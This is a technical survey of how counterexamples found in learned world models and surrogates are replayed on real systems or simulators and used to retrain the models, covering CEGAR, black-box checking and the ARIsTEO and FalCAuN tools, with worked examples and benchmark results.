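# Replaying counterexamples from learned world models in the real system to retrain the model

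## Three levels of checking: abstraction, network and real system

A learned dynamics model, or world model, is fitted to data and predicts a system's next state from its current state and the input or action applied to it. Engineers fit such models to cars, satellites, water plants and robots, largely because running the model costs much less than running the system. They can then search the model for unsafe behaviour far more widely than they could search the system itself. But the model will be wrong in places, so unsafe behaviour found in it may not occur in the real system.

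One remedy is to replay the crash by starting the real system in the same state, giving it the same inputs and recording what happens. If the system crashes, the engineers have found a fault. If it doesn't, they have found an error in the model and can use the recorded data to retrain it before searching again. "Real system" here means whatever the learned model stands in for. That may be a physical machine, but in much of the published work it is a detailed, slow simulator, and a replay on a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator itself.

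### Traces, requirements and robustness values

The real system is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the input, and the learned model is $\hat f$. Both turn a start state and a sequence of inputs into a trace, the list of states that follow. The distance between $\hat f(s,a)$ and $f(s,a)$ is the one-step error. When the model runs for fifty steps, every step after the first starts from a predicted state, so small one-step errors can grow into a large error in the trace.

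A safety requirement is a condition that every allowed trace must meet. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) required a self-driving car to keep its centre more than 2.5 m from a pedestrian's centre throughout a right turn. A counterexample is a start state and input sequence whose trace breaks the requirement. A counterexample for the model may not be one for the real system.

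Besides checking whether a trace passes or fails, engineers compute a robustness value, which measures how clearly it does so. The value is positive when the trace satisfies the requirement and negative when it breaks it. For the pedestrian, it is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5 m, so a closest approach of 2.23 m gives −0.27 and one of 5.85 m gives +3.35. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) gives the standard rules for more complicated requirements. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" the maximum over time, "and" the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.

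The robustness value can also guide a search. Falsification means searching for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists, and it typically works by changing the inputs to lower the robustness value until it turns negative. However, the value measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates the formula, not how much harm occurs. Fremont and colleagues measured distance from centre to centre, and a car is much longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian approaching from the side could break the 2.5 m rule without a near-collision.

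### Refining an abstraction

Falsification can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. A model checker can prove this because it covers every reachable state, but there may be too many states to cover. A circuit with 500 latches has up to $2^{500}$ states, and a model with real-valued speeds and positions has infinitely many. An abstraction groups these states into a manageable number of cells. To keep every behaviour of the original, it must include a move from cell A to cell B whenever at least one state in A can move to a state in B. This usually adds some behaviours that the original does not have.

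Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) used this idea to build a procedure usually called CEGAR, after the title of their paper, *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. They prove that a requirement on all traces that holds for the abstraction also holds for the concrete model it describes. The converse fails, as they show with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow and must always get back to red. If green and yellow are put into one cell, "go", the move from green to yellow becomes a move from "go" to itself. The abstraction then has a trace in which the light leaves red and stays in "go" forever, which the concrete light never does. Clarke and colleagues call such a counterexample spurious.

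Their procedure builds a coarse abstraction, checks it, and tests any counterexample against the concrete model. If the counterexample matches a concrete trace, it is a real bug. If not, the procedure follows the abstract trace to the first step that no concrete trace can match, splits the abstract state there, and checks again. Finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard, so they use a fast heuristic that produces a slightly larger model. On a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which two existing versions of the checker could not handle, the procedure found a subtle error after three refinements.

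Abstraction can also be applied to a neural network instead of a circuit. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons to get a smaller network, and splits them when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) abstracts a network that predicts dynamics into an interval Markov decision process, a finite model whose transitions have ranges of probability instead of single values. It then refines that model adaptively. The resulting guarantees hold for the network. Whether they also hold for the system the network imitates depends on how good the imitation is, which refining the abstraction does not change.

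### Adding the real system

For Clarke and colleagues, the concrete model was the design itself, so a counterexample that survived the test was a bug. A learned model is only an estimate, so a counterexample found in it may reflect the model's error instead. Low average error gives little assurance, because a search for violations does not sample average cases. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a dynamics network with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. Verification certified it to within a tolerance of 0.1 over 99.03% of the input domain, but still found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded the tolerance. A search that minimizes robustness tends to end up in such regions when the error there makes the system look worse than it is.

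Hence a third level. The whole loop runs as follows.

1. Run the real system, record traces and train the network on them.
2. Build an abstraction that covers every behaviour of the network.
3. Check the abstraction against the requirement. If it passes, stop: the requirement holds for the network.
4. If it fails, take the abstract counterexample and run the network from a matching start state with matching inputs. If the network's trace is safe, refine the abstraction and go back to step 3.
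5. If the network's trace breaks the requirement as well, replay the start state and inputs on the real system.
6. If the real trace breaks the requirement, report a fault.
7. If the real trace is safe, add it to the training data, retrain the network and go back to step 2.

The test that takes the most people and time comes last. Steps 3 and 4 need only a computer, whereas Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up and calibrate one scenario on a test track, and another half-day for around 25 runs.

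Checking an abstract trace has three possible outcomes. If the network does not reproduce the trace, the abstraction was too coarse, and no test on the real system is needed. If the network reproduces it but the real system does not, the counterexample is a false alarm caused by an error in the learned model, and it calls for new data, a retrained network and a new abstraction. If both reproduce it, the fault is real.

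This list omits missed failures, which are real violations that the learned model predicts to be safe. A missed failure yields no counterexample, so step 5 never replays it and step 7 never corrects it. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its world model has no data on the forklifts that drive there, so it predicts that the shortcut is safe. The loop therefore corrects only errors that make the system look more dangerous than it is, although errors that make it look safer are worse.

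Both errors, false alarms and missed failures, turned up when Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln with self-driving software on a track with a pedestrian dummy. Their model was a hand-built simulator and they did not retrain it, so this is evidence about replay only. They simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% broke the requirement, then picked seven and drove them 23 times in all. Of eight runs of predicted failures, five were unsafe, including one collision. One predicted failure had a simulated robustness value of −0.27, where a negative value means the requirement was broken. Its four replays gave −0.44, −0.26, +1.52 and +3.69, so the same counterexample was confirmed twice and was a false alarm twice. A single replay on a physical machine is therefore weaker evidence than step 7 implies. Another case had a simulated value of +3.35, well above zero, but its first run on the track gave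 −0.56. The team found this missed failure only because it also drove five cases that were safe in simulation, which the loop above never does.

### A car that brakes better than its model

Suppose a car must stop within 40 m. From speed $v$ with constant deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$. The real car brakes at 6 m/s², but the network has learned 4 m/s². The car may start at 16 or 20 m/s, and the abstraction puts both speeds in one cell and uses the longest stopping distance in that cell for both. Under the network, this is the 50 m needed from 20 m/s, so the model checker flags a crash at either speed.

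Take the crash at 16 m/s. The network itself predicts $16^2/8 = 32$ m, a robustness value of 40 − 32 = +8. The crash came from lumping the two speeds together, and splitting the cell gets rid of it. Nobody has to drive the car. (Clarke and colleagues would not call the cell's counterexample spurious as a whole, since one of its two members does crash in the network. Taking the start speeds one at a time just makes the two kinds of error easier to see.)

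At 20 m/s, splitting cannot remove the counterexample, because the network itself predicts a stopping distance of $20^2/8 = 50$ m and a robustness value of −10. The counterexample is therefore replayed on the real car, which stops in $20^2/12 = 33.3$ m, with a robustness value of +6.7. This is a false alarm, and the recorded stop goes into the training data. The recording is more useful than a "safe" label because every step of the trace shows the car decelerating at 6 m/s², where the network predicted 4.

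If the retrained network has learned 6 m/s² at both speeds, the worst distance in the original coarse cell is 33.3 m, and the cell passes without the split at 16 m/s. That split repaired an abstraction of the network as it was before retraining.

### Why retraining is different from refining

Refinement changes the abstraction but leaves the concrete model fixed. Each split of an abstract state removes only behaviours that the concrete model lacks, so any property the checker has proved for all traces still holds. A model with finitely many states allows only finitely many splits, and Clarke and colleagues can guarantee, for a large class of requirements, that their procedure ends in a real counterexample or a proof.

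Retraining changes the network being checked. Its predictions at different inputs depend on the same weights, so fitting the stop from 20 m/s can change the prediction at any other input. Suppose the new weights give a deceleration of 3 m/s² at 16 m/s. The predicted stop is then 42.7 m, and the car crashes in the model from a speed that passed in the previous round. The network could also predict too short a stop, for instance at 25 m/s, where the real car would need 52 m. The old abstraction covers the behaviours of the old network, so a proof that relies on it does not apply to the new one.

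In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) tested how often ordinary retraining breaks properties that a network had been verified to satisfy. Of 42 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, 5 lost their verified property. Two image classifiers lost all 50 of their robustness properties, while a network trained on census data kept all 10 of its fairness properties. Pham and Sun conjecture that the damage depends mainly on how far the new data differ from the old, and the image classifiers had to learn whole new classes. A replay loop keeps sampling the same system, so retraining should do less damage, although counterexamples come by design from unusual parts of the system's behaviour. None of these networks was a dynamics model, so the results show that retraining can break verified properties but are weak evidence of how often it would do so in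 a replay loop.

Pham and Sun also propose a way to keep proofs valid when a network is retrained. They attach to each proof a certificate that gives bounds for every neuron, generate a few extra training samples from the region that the proof covers, and penalise weight changes that would break the bounds. If the proof still fails, they adjust individual neurons until it holds again. All the properties still held after retraining with this method. Preserving proofs can help a replay loop, but it can also preserve a missed failure, because the old network may have been proved safe in a region where its predictions were wrong.

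Faster re-checking avoids that problem, since it lets the predictions change and reuses only the work done for the earlier proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the proof for the original network to speed up the proof for its update. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) gives conditions under which parts of an old proof carry over, in the best case cutting the time to 0.16% of the original. But its method is meant for fine-tuning with a very small learning rate, which barely changes the weights. Kötz and colleagues retrain from scratch in every round so that the trajectories collected first do not dominate the model, and the new network may have little in common with the previous one.

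*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) replays counterexamples from a neural network on a simulator. When one is spurious, it removes that point from the search set and continues searching instead of retraining the network. This is quick, and every earlier result about the network still holds. However, the network's error remains uncorrected, and in a continuous state space the next spurious counterexample may be right next to the one just removed.

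### What has been built

As of late 2026, no published system seems to run all three levels with a neural model and physical hardware, though several run part of the loop.

In the closest work, an older paper titled *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) group logged states into cells, learn a Markov chain over the cells and check the chain's probability of reaching a bad state. If the chain fails this check, they draw fresh traces from the real system and use a statistical test to decide whether the counterexample is spurious. If it is, a classifier finds a new condition that splits the cell responsible, and they learn the chain again. The method has three levels, but its model is not neural, and it treats a spurious counterexample as a fault in the abstraction.

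Wang and colleagues' main test case was a water treatment plant, which they simulated because experiments on the real plant were too dangerous. In one of three configurations, the final chain put the probability of the raw water tank running too low at 0.23, while a long simulation put it at 0.33. If the permitted maximum had been 0.3, the chain would have met the requirement even though the simulated plant violated it. They acknowledge that their positive result, that the property holds, depends on the learned model being correct.

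Later systems mostly drop the abstraction. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) takes inspiration from CEGAR, but replaces the abstract model with a numerical surrogate and refinement with retraining. A surrogate is a learned dynamics model used in place of a system that takes a lot of time or resources to run. *Active Fuzzing for Testing and Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) does use physical hardware. It retrains a model of a water purification testbed on new samples, but it selects them with an active-learning rule and uses no model checker.

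| Work | Abstraction | Learned model | Replay or new data from | Response to a model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | yes | Markov chain | simulator | split a cell, relearn the chain |
| Adams and colleagues | yes | neural network | none | none |
| Menghi and colleagues | no | fitted surrogate | slow simulator | retrain |
| Kötz and colleagues | no | neural differential equation | benchmark simulators | retrain from scratch |
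| *Active Fuzzing* | no | regression model | physical testbed | retrain on chosen samples |

Other work uses only part of this approach. Naeem and Seceleanu (2025), in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, feed the outputs of a neural model of a boiler to a model checker, which catches physically implausible predictions, such as a boiler that cools while its burner heats up. This finds model errors without a replay, but only those that break a rule someone has written. *World Action Verifier* (2026) executes the actions on which its internal checks disagree most and retrains on the results. It has no safety requirement, so it looks for any error rather than dangerous ones in particular, but this also avoids the bias towards false alarms. *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes a safety filter more cautious at run time in response to observed prediction errors, and tests this in simulation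 and on robot hardware.

Delgrange's proposal comes closest to describing the full loop. In it, a verifier checks a learned world model as it develops and requests more data or a better model when the safety margin shrinks. The proposal is a research agenda that nobody has yet fully built. For the large models that robots now use, even the data-collection half of the loop is unsettled. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) finds methods that generate failures and methods that diagnose them, but concludes that a repeated, error-driven collection loop still "requires further evaluation".

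## Black-box checking: the loop for finite-state systems

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis published the first full version of the loop in *Black Box Checking* (1999). It includes a step to find failures that the model misses, which replaying the model's counterexamples never reveals. They had in mind a buyer who must accept a system, such as a telephone switch, without seeing its design or code. Their method learns a finite-state machine from the system's responses, model-checks the machine and replays any counterexample on the system. If the machine passes the model check, the method tests whether it matches the system. The method needs no separate abstraction, because a model checker can search a finite machine completely.

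The method assumes that the tester knows which inputs exist and can reset the system to its one initial state at any time. The system must be deterministic, so that the same inputs after a reset always have the same effect, and it must have at most $n$ states, where the tester knows $n$. The tester cannot see the state and learns only whether each input worked or failed. A failed input leaves the state unchanged. Peled and colleagues say that the method needs only small changes to handle systems with richer outputs.

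### Learning a machine by queries

The learner is an algorithm by Dana Angluin. *Adaptive Model Checking* (Groce, Peled and Yannakakis, 2006) describes it as keeping a table of experiments. Each row is an input sequence that leads from the initial state to some state, and each column is a sequence to try next. Each cell records whether the system can run the row's sequence followed by the column's after a reset. The algorithm treats two rows with the same entries as one state until an experiment gives them different entries.

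Suppose a tank holds two units of water and starts empty. "Fill" works unless the tank is full, and "drain" works unless it is empty. The requirement is that three fills in a row never work. The learner first tries each input once from the empty state, where fill works and drain fails. No test has yet distinguished the state after a fill from the initial state, so the first learned machine has a single state, in which fill always works.

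The model checker returns the counterexample fill, fill, fill. The third fill fails on the real tank, so the counterexample is a false alarm, and the learner adds the sequence and its prefixes to the table as new rows. The table is now inconsistent because it represents the initial state and the state after two fills as one state, but another fill works in the first and fails in the second. The learner adds "fill" as a column to separate them. It then adds "drain", which separates the initial state from the state after one fill.

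| Inputs after a reset | then fill | then drain |
|---|---|---|
| none | works | fails |
| fill | works | works |
| fill, fill | fails | works |

The three different rows give the machine three states, and this machine is correct. The table keeps every answer, so two rows that differ will still differ after the learner adds more columns. The machine's predictions for untried sequences may change between rounds, but the learner never merges two states that it has separated. A neural network may lose such distinctions when it is retrained.

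### Testing a machine that passes

The three-state machine meets the requirement, but the real tank might have a fault that no experiment has triggered yet. Conformance testing looks for differences between the machine and the system by running a planned set of input sequences on the system and comparing the results with the machine's predictions. Peled and colleagues use the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow found independently. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes each W-method test as having three parts. The test first applies inputs that lead to one of the machine's states, then up to $k+1$ arbitrary inputs, and finally a sequence from a set that tells all the machine's states apart. If the system has at most $k$ more states than the machine and passes every test, the two behave identically on all of the infinitely many input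 sequences.

The arbitrary inputs in the middle are meant to reach states that the machine lacks, and they account for most of the testing. If the tank can have no more than three states, $k$ is 0 and there are at most 18 tests. That is three beginnings times three middles (no input, fill or drain) times two endings. If the tank could have up to ten states, there are up to 3,066 tests. An otherwise identical system with ten inputs instead of two would need up to about 670 million.

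The complete method has four steps.

1. Learn a machine from experiments on the system.
2. Check the machine against the requirement.
3. If it fails, reset the system and replay the counterexample. If the violation occurs, report it. If not, give the sequence to the learner and go back to step 2.
4. If it passes, run conformance tests on the assumption that the system has as many states as the machine, then one more, and so on up to $n$. If a test fails, give that sequence to the learner and go back to step 2. If all pass, report that the system meets the requirement.

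Step 4 catches missed failures. If the system breaks a requirement that the machine satisfies, the two must behave differently on some input sequence, and with a correct $n$ the tests will include such a sequence.

A counterexample to a requirement that something must eventually happen ends in a cycle that repeats forever. The cycle can't be replayed forever, so Peled and colleagues repeat it $n+1$ times. The system has at most $n$ states, so at least two repetitions must start from the same state, which means the system can repeat the cycle forever.

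### Why the loop ends with a correct verdict

Every disagreement between the learned machine and the system, whether from a replay or a conformance test, makes the learner add at least one state. The learned machine never has more states than the smallest machine that behaves like the system, which has at most $n$, so fewer than $n$ disagreements can occur before the loop ends. If the loop ends with a violation, that violation has occurred on the system itself. If it ends with success, the tests have established that the machine and the system are equivalent, and the model checker has proved the requirement for the machine.

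Because the system is assumed to be deterministic, a single replay is conclusive. On the test track, by contrast, the same predicted failure occurred in only two runs out of four. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) drops this assumption by learning Markov decision processes, in which an input can lead to several states with different probabilities. Reliable resets let the tester start every experiment from the same state, and Peled and colleagues leave the case without reliable resets as an open problem.

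The bound $n$ is the hardest assumption to justify. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that no finite set of tests is enough without some such assumption. A system can behave correctly for the length of the longest test and fail on the next input. They also doubt that a tester can usually find a small bound, because each extra yes/no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the system is within $k$ inputs of a state that known sequences reach. The W-method's tests are also complete under this assumption, which allows for a number of extra states that grows exponentially with $k$, but the tester still has to accept it without proof.

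A tester who doesn't know a bound on the system's size can run the loop until time runs out. Any safety violation the loop finds is still real. If it finds none, the tester learns only that either the system is correct or both the system and its shortest counterexample exceed a certain size.

### The combination lock

Peled and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the exponential worst case, using the combination-lock automaton that Edward Moore introduced in 1956. Its $n$ states form a line. In each state except the last, one correct input leads to the next state and every other input leads back to the start. The last state is a dead end where no input works. To reach it, the tester must enter the $n-1$ correct inputs one after another.

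Until the tester enters the full combination, every input to the lock works, so its responses are identical to those of a harmless machine in which every input always works.

Suppose there are $p$ possible inputs, and therefore $p^{n-1}$ possible combinations, and a deterministic tester declares the harmless machine free of dead ends after fewer than $p^{n-1}$ inputs. That run contains fewer than $p^{n-1}$ stretches of $n-1$ consecutive inputs, so it leaves out at least one combination. A lock with that combination would have given the same responses, so the tester would have chosen the same inputs and wrongly declared the lock free of dead ends. Any deterministic method that is always right must therefore use on the order of $p^{n-1}$ inputs in the worst case.

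With 10 inputs and 7 states, that is $10^6$. At one input per second, the test would take eleven and a half days. With 13 states, it would take more than 30,000 years. A small change to the lock gives the same bound for checking requirements in general.

Peled and colleagues call these machines "rather pathological", and they show that faults are usually much easier to find. For almost all machines whose transitions and outputs are drawn at random, the loop finds an existing fault after a test whose length grows only polynomially with the number of states. Proving that there is no fault remains expensive. Let $l$ be the number of states in the smallest machine that behaves like the system, and $m$ the number in the automaton that describes forbidden behaviour. The worst-case time to find an existing fault is of order

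$$l^3 p^{\,l} + l^2 m n.$$

If there is no fault, the conformance tests add a term of order $l^3 p^{\,n-l+1}$ to the running time, where $l$ is the system's actual size, $n$ is the tester's bound on that size, and $p$ is the number of inputs. The exponential part of the time needed to find a fault depends on $l$, but ruling one out also takes longer the further $n$ exceeds $l$. With ten inputs, raising $n$ by one makes the added term ten times larger.

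### Starting from an inaccurate model

Engineers often already have a model, perhaps of an earlier version of the system. Groce and colleagues use it to initialize the learner, a method they call adaptive model checking. They check the old model and replay any counterexample on the current system. If the system does not reproduce it, they start the learner with a table whose rows are labelled with sequences that reach the old model's states and whose columns are labelled with sequences that tell those states apart. Only these labels come from the old model. The learner fills in the table by running every experiment on the current system, so an outdated model can waste time but cannot introduce false entries. If the old model is still accurate, the learner recovers it without conformance tests.

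They tried this on a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several memories. The "real system" was itself a finite-state model of the protocol, and they deliberately introduced differences between it and the model they started from. On a version with 529 states, finding a violation took 1,234 seconds from scratch and 195 seconds with both rows and columns from the old model. On a version with 136 states, finding one violation took 13,917 seconds from scratch and 7 seconds with the old model. Across all their settings, the speed-up ranged from about 1.2 to about 2,000 times, much wider than the "2.2 to 100 times" in their summary.

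Starting from the old model can lead to a larger model and a longer counterexample. For the first violation above, learning from scratch found a 90-step counterexample with a machine of 258 states, while adaptive model checking rebuilt 489 states before finding one of 211 steps. How much the old model helps also depends on what has changed. The learner quickly detects that a transition has disappeared, but it may fail to distinguish newly added states, because the old columns were not chosen to separate them. In the worst case, the only change is that the user must first enter a security code. The learner must then find the code before it can reach the rest of the system, as with a combination lock.

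Groce and colleagues also explain that a learned machine is less useful for proofs than the abstractions in CEGAR because, unlike them, it may lack behaviours that the system has. It therefore can't be used to prove anything about the system until the two are equivalent.

### How quickly the loop finds violations

*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), the first systematic evaluation of the method, also shows this difference between finding faults and ruling them out. In most earlier applications, engineers had learned the full machine before running the model checker. Pellen and colleagues compared that practice with the 1999 procedure, which checks every intermediate machine. They also added a monitor that reports a violation as soon as any experiment triggers one.

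Pellen and colleagues used 77 benchmark models: 8 of Bluetooth devices, 39 of software for the encrypted-connection protocols SSH and DTLS, and 30 from the industrial part of RERS 2019, a competition for verification tools. The RERS models come from controller software by ASML, which makes machines for chip factories. They simulated each system from a finite-state machine learned from it in earlier projects, rather than running the original devices or programs. Learning an SSH model takes about 40 seconds in simulation but took two days on a real implementation, and they estimate that all their experiments would have taken decades on real implementations. This choice of benchmarks favours the method, because every one is a deterministic finite-state machine, as the method requires.

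The benchmarks contain 310 violations of safety requirements, 118 of them in systems for which full learning succeeded. Black-box checking found these 118 with an average of 3% of the queries (input sequences run on the system) that full learning needed, and 53% in the worst case. It needed fewer queries because it could stop while the learned machine was still very incomplete. For one RERS system with 3,966 states, learned machines with an average of 14 states were enough to show that it breaks 5 of its 17 requirements.

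Where requirements held, black-box checking needed almost as many queries as full learning, an average of 120,833 against 121,945. Both figures leave out the final round of conformance testing, which is often the most demanding step. The experimenters had the correct machine to compare with, so they stopped as soon as the learned one matched it. Someone testing a real black box could not tell when the two matched and would have to keep running conformance tests. In the two-day SSH project, about half the time went on testing the final machine.

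The method also found violations in systems too large to learn in full. It found 96% of the violations in the RERS set, although this figure appears to count any violation found in at least one of 50 runs with different random seeds. A single run found on average 278 of the 310 violations in the whole collection. Since every run found all 128 violations outside RERS, the average run found about 150 of the 182 in RERS, or 82%, which is still a strong result for systems of this size. However, the RERS organisers generated the requirements automatically, so these violations may be easier or harder to find than the ones engineers care about.

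Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a random tester that remembers which sequences it has tried. It found 32 of 48 violations with ten tests for every query black-box checking had needed. But they had chosen those 48 because black-box checking found them with moderate effort, so the comparison provides little evidence about violations that are hard for black-box checking to find.

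### Continuous systems

A car's transmission has infinitely many possible inputs and states, since the throttle can take any value between 0 and 100. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) adapts the loop to such systems with a tool called FalCAuN, which translates between continuous signals and a finite alphabet. In the experiments, the real system was a simulator of an automatic transmission. The learner had only four inputs, each combining a throttle of 0 or 100 with a brake setting of 0 or 325. The output at each step showed only which inequalities from the requirements held, such as whether the speed was below 120.

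FalCAuN also replaces the conformance tests. If the simulator violates a requirement that the learned machine satisfies, the two disagree on the inputs that cause the violation. FalCAuN therefore searches the simulator for inputs with a low robustness value, using a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines the best sequences so far. It gives the learner any sequence on which the simulator and the machine disagree. If the search runs out of time, FalCAuN treats the two as equivalent.

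Violations that FalCAuN reports are still reliable, because each has occurred in the simulator. But a report of success is no longer guaranteed to be correct, because a search with a time limit can miss a difference between the learned machine and the system. Going back to conformance tests would not restore the guarantee, since nobody knows a bound on the number of states that the translated system needs. Even a perfect machine for the four inputs would not cover other inputs, such as half throttle.

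Using only extreme inputs is often less limiting than it sounds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that a car's speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The simulated car reaches 120.2 if it stays at full throttle, but only 119.6 if it eases off a few seconds before the end. In Waga's experiments, FalCAuN found violations of at least as many requirements, on average, as Breach, an established falsification tool that could use the whole range of input values. In one group of nine requirements, a violation meant going too fast early on and then slowing down sharply. FalCAuN found violations of 6.9 of these on average, and Breach 2.6.

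A newer method searches for violations without learning an automaton. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose inputs based on the results of earlier runs. On 14 of 21 requirements from a 2025 competition that included FalCAuN, this took fewer simulations than the existing tools needed.

Engineers can check a learned automaton against new requirements without running the simulator again. Waga tested how well this works by checking ten automata learned for one group of requirements against four other requirements. The model checker found 34 counterexamples, but only 5 were real violations in the simulator, all of the same requirement. The false alarms were mostly near misses, with average robustness values between 3.2 and 4.2 for the three requirements that had no real violations. The automata modeled the transmission roughly correctly, but they weren't accurate enough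 near the new limits to be used without more replays and learning.

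## ARIsTEO and Koopman surrogates: refitting simple models of slow simulators

FalCAuN has to turn a simulator's signals into a small alphabet before it can learn a state machine. ARIsTEO, built by Menghi and colleagues, keeps the signals as numbers and fits an equation to them. It then searches the equation for violations and uses the slow simulator only for replays. In every experiment below, the "real system" is a simulator, usually written in Simulink, a graphical language for control models.

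### Why a surrogate pays

Menghi and colleagues' main case was a satellite model from the company LuxSpace. Its four inputs are the temperatures of onboard components such as the gyroscope, and its output is the satellite's orientation. The orientation must stay within 2 degrees of its target for 24 hours, so the robustness value is the lowest value of 2 minus the pointing error during the day. (The paper prints this subtraction the other way round, which would turn accurate pointing into a violation.)

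Simulating one day with this model takes about 84 minutes. Falsification tools often try hundreds or thousands of inputs, and 1,000 simulations would take 58 days. Menghi and colleagues estimated that running all their experiments on the model would take around 50 years.

With a surrogate, most of those trials take very little time. In timing runs on the satellite, testing one input directly took 139 minutes on average, and one round of ARIsTEO took 164. In the extra 25 minutes, ARIsTEO refitted its surrogate and could try 100 inputs on it. Only the first round took much longer, at 282 minutes, because ARIsTEO must run the simulator once before it has any data to fit.

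### ARIsTEO line by line

The user first describes the allowed inputs. For the satellite, each temperature follows a smooth curve through 16 values, most of them between −20 and 50 degrees, so the search varies 64 numbers. ARIsTEO then works as follows.

1. In the first round, run the simulator on one input and fit a surrogate to the result.
2. In every later round, refit the surrogate to all the runs so far.
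3. Search the surrogate for an input that breaks the requirement, trying at most a set number of candidates.
4. Run that input on the simulator. If it breaks the requirement there too, return it and stop.
5. Otherwise start the next round, unless the simulator runs have used up the budget. In that case, return nothing.

An empty result means only that the budget ran out, not that the requirement holds, as ARIsTEO has no conformance tests.

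The fitting in steps 1 and 2 is system identification, an established engineering method for building equations from a system's measured inputs and outputs. The simplest equation that ARIsTEO offers, called arx, predicts the next output $y$ from a few past outputs and a few past inputs $u$:

$$y(t) = a_1 y(t-1) + \dots + a_{n_a} y(t-n_a) + b_1 u(t-n_k) + \dots + b_{n_b} u(t-n_k-n_b+1) + e(t)$$

Here $e$ is noise. The user chooses how many past values to include ($n_a$ and $n_b$) and how long an input takes to have an effect ($n_k$). The fit then finds the coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$ that minimise the mean squared error on the recorded runs.

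There are six alternatives. Armax also includes past noise, and Box–Jenkins describes the noise more generally still. Transfer functions and state-space models are linear models in continuous time. The last two are nonlinear. Nlarx replaces the sum with a nonlinear function, which can be a neural network, and Hammerstein–Wiener puts a linear model between two nonlinear ones.

One satellite run provides about 2.8 million data points for fitting the surrogate, but they all come from a single day with one set of temperature curves. The surrogate may therefore be inaccurate for very different temperatures, and replays are supposed to supply the missing data.

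### What refitting does to a false alarm

After a false alarm, ARIsTEO adds the new run to the old ones and recomputes the coefficients, but keeps the structure the user chose. Menghi and colleagues considered switching to a more complex structure at this point, but judged that too disruptive without knowledge of the system.

This kind of refitting may not remove the false alarm. Suppose a car must stay at or below 120 km/h, and the surrogate predicts its top speed as a constant times the throttle percentage. In the first run, the car reaches 70 km/h at 50% throttle, so the fitted constant is 1.4 and the surrogate predicts 140 km/h at full throttle. In the replay, the car reaches only 118 km/h, because air resistance grows with speed.

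The best constant for both runs is

$$\frac{50 \times 70 + 100 \times 118}{50^2 + 100^2} = 1.224,$$

which still gives 122.4 km/h at full throttle. The surrogate predicts a violation for the very input that the simulator has just shown to be safe. A second replay of that input lowers the prediction to 120.4, and only a third brings it under the limit, to 119.7. A surrogate of this form is a straight line through the origin, and no such line passes through both data points, so the fit has to compromise between them. In CEGAR, by contrast, splitting an abstract state removes the spurious counterexample for good.

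### The 2019 experiments

Menghi and colleagues first tried 35 configurations, five for each structure, on five public models that run quickly. Two modeled home heating, and the others modeled a car's automatic transmission, a fuel controller and a medical device. They ranked the configurations by how often and how soon they led to real violations, rather than by how accurately they predicted. The two best were a Box–Jenkins model and a state-space model, both linear. They chose the Box–Jenkins model because it needed fewer rounds.

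They then compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, an open-source tool that runs every candidate on the simulator. ARIsTEO uses S-Taliro for its own search, so the comparison shows fairly directly what the surrogate adds. Because the public models are fast, giving both tools the same running time would have hidden any benefit from the surrogate. They instead gave each tool as many rounds as it could have completed in equal time on the satellite model, for instance 15 for ARIsTEO and 19 for S-Taliro, and repeated each setting 100 times.

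Menghi and colleagues report that ARIsTEO found 23.9% more violations than S-Taliro. This figure is a difference in percentage points. ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of runs, twice S-Taliro's rate of about 24%. Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from the transmission model, where ARIsTEO's average success rate was 95% and S-Taliro's was 8%. On the two heating models, both tools rarely found violations and did about equally well. The team had picked ARIsTEO's configuration on these same five models, which probably inflates its success rate.

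They also report that ARIsTEO took 31.3% less time, but the average times they give are about 19 and 25 hours, a difference of 24%. They estimated these times from the number of rounds instead of measuring them.

On the satellite itself, they tested three requirements under two sets of temperature ranges, which their abstract counts as two versions of the model. ARIsTEO found a violation in all six cases, in about four hours each. S-Taliro, which they ran on the two stricter requirements, found none in the same time. But four hours allows only two or three direct simulations, so S-Taliro had little chance of finding one. ARIsTEO succeeded in its first round every time, so it never had to refit its surrogate. The satellite study therefore shows that a surrogate fitted to a single run can point to real violations, but it doesn't test refitting.

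### Koopman surrogates

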